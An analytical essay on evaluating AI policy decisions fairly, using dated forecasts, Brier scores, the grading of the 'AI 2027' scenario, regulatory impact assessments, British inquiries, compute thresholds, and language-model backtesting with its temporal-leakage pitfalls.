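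Anthropic paused when it no longer had a general commitment to stop. The company had written in April that it might consider pausing even where its remaining promises did not apply, and the July edition says that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Defenders of version 3.0 can argue that the pause shows the old promise was unnecessary. Critics can reply that Anthropic would have paused earlier or for longer if the promise had still been in force. The August documents can't settle this, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which safeguards the old policy would have required by then, or whether the company would have declared that it lacked them.

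## Forecasts, impact assessments and inquiries that show what was known beforehand

Critics could check Karnofsky's account of the first scaling policies against texts from 2023. Such documents are the most direct protection against hindsight bias, because a dated note that records the original number can settle arguments about what somebody expected.

Records written before the outcome don't settle every argument about a decision. A forecast can predate the outcome and still have been unreasonable. Officials also write down the reasons they are willing to show a reviewer, which may not be the reasons that persuaded them. And a reader who knows the outcome can quote selectively. Suppose an agency's file on a new rule contains 50 independent warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A critic who finds a warning that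 came true should read the other 49 before concluding that officials ignored good advice.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast expressed as a probability. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)².

Lower Brier scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and one who exaggerates to 95% will average about 0.18. The rule therefore rewards people for stating what they believe.

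Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives events an 80% chance will get a Brier score of 0.64, the score for a miss, one time in five, and has an 89% chance of getting it at least once in ten such forecasts. Suppose a critic thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's 80% events happen 80% of the time or only 70%. After one miss, the critic should raise the probability of overconfidence from 50% to 60%. If only 12 of 20 such events happen, the critic should raise it from 50% to about 84%.

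*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes instructions telling language models that calibration and resolution both lower, and so improve, a Brier score. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated without having any resolution. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting the politics and effects of AI policies, counts 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 have become law. Anyone who gave every bill a 2.5% chance would have an excellent average score of about 0.024 without being able to tell one bill from another. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of such a simple rule.

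Few people attach probabilities to claims about AI. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one exception, a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a larger set of forecasts, from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

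That is weak evidence against the forecasters, since it comes from three decisions by one company in one year. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Forecasts about AI governance often depend on standards that the company or agency involved can abolish.

The same respondents came close on most tests of AI ability but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. If this is typical, policymakers should trust forecasts of what models can do more than forecasts of what people will do with them, though most AI rules depend on both.

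### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated events in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people within about a year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a reputation for writing such scenarios. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he predicted American limits on chip exports to China in a 2021 post, though he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022.

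AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measured quantity moved compared with the group's own scenario, and concludes that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, below the 85% the scenario predicted.

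The 65% figure depends on choices the authors made after seeing the results. They averaged by category, whereas the average of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%. They chose categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which would otherwise dominate the result. This is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had announced it in 2025.

It is also unclear which document counts as the forecast. One prediction concerned the length of coding tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the group's 2025 model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as a graph the group had published. The graph contained an error, but a strict grader would still use it because that is what readers saw.

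New evidence can even change the starting estimate against which a forecast is judged. The scenario estimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, but a later METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks its early-2025 estimate was too high, and its estimate for late 2025 is about the same as that original figure. Comparing the two figures makes it look as if almost nothing changed during 2025, but much of the shortfall from the forecast comes from correcting the starting estimate. One of the scenario's authors made this point on the blog Second Thoughts, in a dispute about how to interpret the low score for this item.

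Flaws in the test may explain the worst miss. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct answers. Models may therefore have made some of the missing progress without it showing in their scores.

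The group found most of its descriptive predictions on pace, but these are easier to grade generously. It graded a passage on coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat as "fairly accurate" while conceding that not many people used them that way. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that, until something goes wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended.

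A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a trade-off between vague claims that are likely to be true and specific ones that are useful to think about. If a story has 15 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 3.5%. It is therefore unfair to call such a story refuted or confirmed because of one detail. Official arguments for a new rule often take the form of a story, so an official who wants a fair review later should attach a probability to each part the argument depends on.

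### Forecasts of what a rule would do

Most of these forecasts concern technology, but judging an adopted idea requires conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a government adopts a rule and the probability if it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities is the rule's predicted effect.

There are two difficulties. Only one of the two forecasts can ever get a score, because the government either adopts the rule or doesn't. The second is that governments tend to adopt rules when they are worried. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and a safety rule cuts the chance of a serious accident by a quarter in both cases:

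| | Accident with the rule | Accident without it | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Calm world | 3% | 4% | 20% |

If the government adopts the rule, the world is probably dangerous, and the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 25%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 11%. Perfect forecasters would say that accidents are more than twice as likely with the rule, even though it lowers the risk in both a dangerous world and a safe one. Whoever writes the questions can avoid this by specifying the state of the world in both, or by telling forecasters to assume that officials decided by tossing a coin.

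The Forecasting Research Institute lists conditional policy forecasts among its main activities. Its closest work to a forecast about an AI rule is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could match a team of virologists on a laboratory test, and fell back to 0.4% if companies also safeguarded their models and governments required checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

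These numbers are a useful record of what experts expected safeguards to achieve. But they apply to a package of measures rather than one government's rule, so nobody will be able to tell which part of the package was responsible for a good outcome. Experts may also misjudge the condition these forecasts depend on. Epoch AI cites research in which biology experts and leading forecasters drastically underestimated how much language models could help.

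Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, that combined four possible states of the world in 2030 with probabilities from professional forecasters to look for the policies that would most reduce the danger from misaligned AI. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes making forecasts part of the rule. AI-based evaluators with access to each laboratory's code and notes would estimate the chance of specific disasters, and a high enough estimate would bring regulation into force. Each forecast would be conditional on the company's research continuing as planned, so it would measure the danger but not the effect of a rule. The forecasts would still leave a dated record of what was foreseeable, which reviewers of past decisions almost never have.

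### Official predictions compared with results

For decades, governments have forecast the costs and benefits of proposed rules, and many must publish these impact assessments before adopting a major rule. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared such estimates with later studies of the same rules. They found later studies for 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated the cost of only three.

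The bias mostly disappeared when the economists looked at the cost per unit, such as the price of cleaning up one factory or one tonne of pollution. Campaigners often cite the earlier result to show that industry's warnings about cost are exaggerated, but unit cost estimates by the two main American agencies were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as too low. Officials consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where companies found cheaper methods than predicted.

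The forecast total cost could be too high even when the unit cost was right, because the rule reached fewer factories than expected. If officials expect 100 factories to install a $1 million filter and only 60 do, the total cost is $60 million instead of $100 million. But 40 factories are still polluting, so the officials have probably overestimated the benefits as well. Companies might escape a compute threshold in the same way, and reviewers who looked only at costs would count this as good news.

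Twenty-eight rules out of many thousands is a small, non-random sample. Economists are more likely to revisit rules that were controversial, expensive or easy to measure. In 2005 the White House budget office reached a different conclusion from a set of 47 rules, finding that agencies had more often overstated than understated the ratio of benefits to costs. Harrington replied a year later that he found no bias in the ratio in a larger set. The direction of the average error therefore depends partly on which rules have follow-up studies. The more solid lesson for AI is that evaluators can correct for this selection only if governments commit to a follow-up study when they adopt a rule, before they know whether the results will be embarrassing.

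### How two British inquiries treated hindsight

An inquiry begins because something went wrong, so its members already know the outcome. Lord Butler's committee reported in 2004 on British intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, after the invasion of Iraq had failed to turn up the stockpiles the government had described. The committee used prewar documents to compare what intelligence sources had reported, what analysts concluded from it, and what the government told the public in its September 2002 dossier.

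Someone could have compared the dossier with the intelligence in 2002 without knowing what was in Iraq. The committee found that the dossier left out analysts' warnings about how thin the evidence was, and that its judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence. It was also surprised that nobody re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003, when United Nations inspectors were finding little. These criticisms would stand even if troops had later found the weapons.

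The committee took another precaution by examining cases that had gone well, including the exposure of Libya's weapons programme and of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. It also noticed that analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991 and had overreacted afterwards by leaning towards the worst case. Earlier judgement by outcomes had thus helped to cause the error that the committee was investigating. Butler's remit covered the intelligence but not the decision to go to war, so his report doesn't show whether that decision was reasonable.

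The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions went further and estimated the effect of a different decision. The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Citing a model, the Inquiry concluded that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of first-wave deaths. The figure matches work at Imperial College London, which estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. The uncertainty range for the lower number was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown might have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

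One objection is that people were already staying at home by 23 March, but the model seems to allow for this. If infections had kept doubling every three days, a week's delay would have multiplied them by five, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 80% of the deaths. The estimate of 48% implies much slower growth that week. The objection that the count stops on 1 July is harder to answer. A population with fewer infections in spring would have had less immunity in autumn, so some of those deaths might have happened later instead. The estimate also leaves out the harm that lockdowns do.

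Even if the estimate of 23,000 were exact, it would not show that ministers decided badly, because it would be the same if nobody could have known on 16 March how fast the virus was spreading. The Inquiry relies on other evidence for that, including its finding that February 2020 was a lost month, when governments had enough warning to prepare and did little. It also found that all four UK governments repeated many of the mistakes later that year, when they could no longer blame inexperience. Newspaper headlines mostly reported the 23,000, the finding that is least informative about what ministers could have known.

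The Inquiry also suggested that introducing lighter restrictions sooner might have shortened a compulsory lockdown or even made it unnecessary. This claim deserves less confidence because no comparable estimate supports it.

### Two compute thresholds

The United States and the European Union both adopted compute thresholds, but they left different amounts of evidence about their reasons. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data. The stated aim was to inform the government about models that might threaten national security. The order contains no explanation of either number, and describes both as provisional until the Commerce Department could set its own. No publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations at the time,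 so the drafters presumably wanted to cover the next generation of models and leave existing companies alone.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act's preamble justifies using training compute on the grounds that it was, given the state of the art at the time, one of the relevant approximations of a model's abilities. The European Commission said the threshold would capture the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

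Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable for compute thresholds to work. DeepSeek's V3 model seemed to prove her right, as it took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, under a third of the European threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is milder, describing thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommending that officials be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

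If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as RAND reports, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need 10²⁵ by early 2026. In 2020, OpenAI had already reported a slower trend in image recognition, with the compute needed halving every 16 months. A critic can therefore say without hindsight that the drafters could have foreseen any fixed compute threshold going out of date.

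The drafters of the EU AI Act described its training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations as initial, and expected better algorithms and hardware to require changes. The Commission can amend the number, add other measures of ability and designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. Even if 10²⁵ has aged badly, that alone does not show that the Act was unwise. A fairer test is whether the Commission uses its powers in time. The drafters are more open to criticism for choosing the number without an official estimate of its effects. The Commission published its impact assessment in 2021, before the draft law covered general-purpose models.

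The American case offers much less to judge. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them. Some companies had sent in reports, but the public has never found out whether officials learned anything new from them. The revocation reflects a change of government and is almost no evidence of whether the threshold worked. California and New York later wrote the 10²⁶ threshold into their own laws, so results may eventually come from there.

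### Replaying decisions with language models

If officials left no forecast, a researcher can try to make one afterwards with a backtest, in which a forecaster predicts past events using only information from before they happened. Human experts who have read the news can't do this. A language model trained on older text seems more promising, because its training text ends at a known date, the training cutoff.

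Le and colleagues describe an early system in which a model played politicians, voters and companies deciding on 48 real AI measures from 2023 to 2025. It correctly predicted whether the measure would pass in 77% of cases, with a Brier score of 0.11. It was right in 95% of the clear cases and 66% of the hard ones. They have since replaced this system with a benchmark of 1,233 laws, rules and other official documents, and no longer present the 48 decisions as a current result. In their newer predictions of which measures would pass, a simple rule based only on jurisdiction has a balanced accuracy of 0.86, which is the average of the success rates for measures that passed and measures that failed. A model that read a description of the bill reached 0.80, and 0.89 when it also read about earlier events.

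The 48 decisions tested whether a measure would be adopted, not whether it would do any good. The newer benchmark comes closer to testing that, since it also covers which groups a policy would help or harm. Neither shows what would have happened without a rule that a government has already adopted.

The larger danger is that the model has already learned the outcome in training. Le and colleagues asked several models about six outcomes from 2023 or later, and every model got at least one right. A model with a stated cutoff of September 2021 got four right, so either its training included later text or some of the answers were easy to guess. The model that got only one right could still reproduce many later events when asked in another way.

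A little leaked knowledge can improve a forecast's score a lot. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) assumes that a leak moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the truth, which reduces the Brier score, where lower is better, by a share w(2 − w). Suppose a model with no leaked knowledge would give a law a 40% chance of passing, and the law passed. Its score would be 0.36. If a leak moved the forecast halfway to the truth, the forecast would be 70% and the score 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that full knowledge would give.

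Comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff cannot reliably show whether it had seen the answers, because models also have more legitimate information about the world close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions whose answers came only after their cutoffs, and four still showed the pattern that auditors treat as evidence of cheating. They suggest looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff, a version of the difference-in-differences method.

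Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work either, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably date their knowledge. Fischhoff's students had the same trouble. The choice of questions can also reveal what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so a researcher who builds questions from later news will ask fewer about that company than forecasters would have faced at the time.

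Le and colleagues try to reduce the problem by rewriting cases without names or dates, and by changing the facts. When they moved a vetoed bill on licensing AI developers to the week after a catastrophic AI attack, the early system raised its estimate of the bill's chance of passing to 82%. This shows that the model responds to circumstances, but not that it used them to predict the original veto, since a model that had memorized the veto could still change its answer when the story changed this much.

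Official inquiries also served as the standard for checking a model's answers. Given only neutral facts about 11 failures, including the Fukushima accident and the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, the model named the same broken safeguard as the official report in eight. The reports are famous, so the model had probably seen their conclusions before. Investigators also knew the outcome, so a model that agrees with them may be reproducing their hindsight.

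The safest test is to predict events that haven't happened yet. Le and colleagues have 68 dated predictions about pending measures and will score them after the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A record for one invented rule

Officials could avoid most of this reconstruction by spending an afternoon on the record when they adopt a rule. Suppose a government decides in March 2027 that a developer must give the national testing institute four weeks with any model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations before releasing it. Officials could write down the following that day:

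| Entry | What officials record in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find dangerous abilities before release. Slowing down AI development is not an aim. |
| Alternatives | Voluntary testing, which developers can refuse. The same rule at 10²⁵, which would cover more models than the institute can test. |
| Main forecast | By March 2029 the institute finds a serious flaw that the developer had missed: 60% with the rule, 25% with voluntary testing. |
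| Known weakness | By March 2029 a model below the threshold matches the tested ones in dangerous abilities: 40%. |
| Possible harm | At least one developer refuses to release a model in the country: 20%. |
| Signs of success | Developers fix flaws that the institute found first. |
| Signs of failure | The institute finds only what developers had already reported. Several training runs stop just short of 10²⁶. |
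| Weak evidence | Two years without a disaster. |
| Dissent | The institute's chief engineer puts the main forecast at 30%, not 60%. |
| Review | March 2029, or within three months if the known weakness appears. |

A rule's aim needs to be identified more carefully than it usually is, because otherwise later reviewers can pick whichever aim the rule happened to meet. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly a policy text emphasises five goals, including safety, national security and competition. The scores don't measure whether a policy works, but scoring a draft could show that its text serves a different goal from the one its sponsors announce.

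The decision depended on how much the rule would raise the chance of catching a serious flaw before release. Suppose ministers think catching one is worth ten times the rule's total cost. A gain of 35 percentage points is then worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 times the cost. If the chief engineer is right, the gain is only 5 points, worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times the cost, and the government should keep voluntary testing. The rule breaks even at a gain of 10 points, which corresponds to a forecast of 35%. To judge whether adoption was reasonable, a reviewer can check whether the evidence officials had in 2027 supported a forecast above or below 35%.

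Ministers should file the record with an outside auditor, including any part that has to stay secret. Otherwise officials could write several versions and later release the one that looks best in hindsight.

Suppose that by the autumn of 2028 the institute has found one serious flaw, and someone then carries out an attack using an untested model trained on 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Newspapers call the rule useless. From the record, a reviewer can see that the main forecast came true, scoring 0.16, and so did the known weakness, scoring 0.36. The attack is a strong reason to change the threshold, but it doesn't show that testing fails, because nobody had tested the model. The reviewer still can't score the 25% forecast for voluntary testing. That would require a comparison with a similar country that kept testing voluntary, and the comparison would use the same methods and raise the same doubts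 as the one for the chip controls.

The record also makes later inaction harder to excuse. If the weakness had been visible since the spring and ministers had held no review, a critic could fault them without hindsight, because they had already written down what should prompt them to act.
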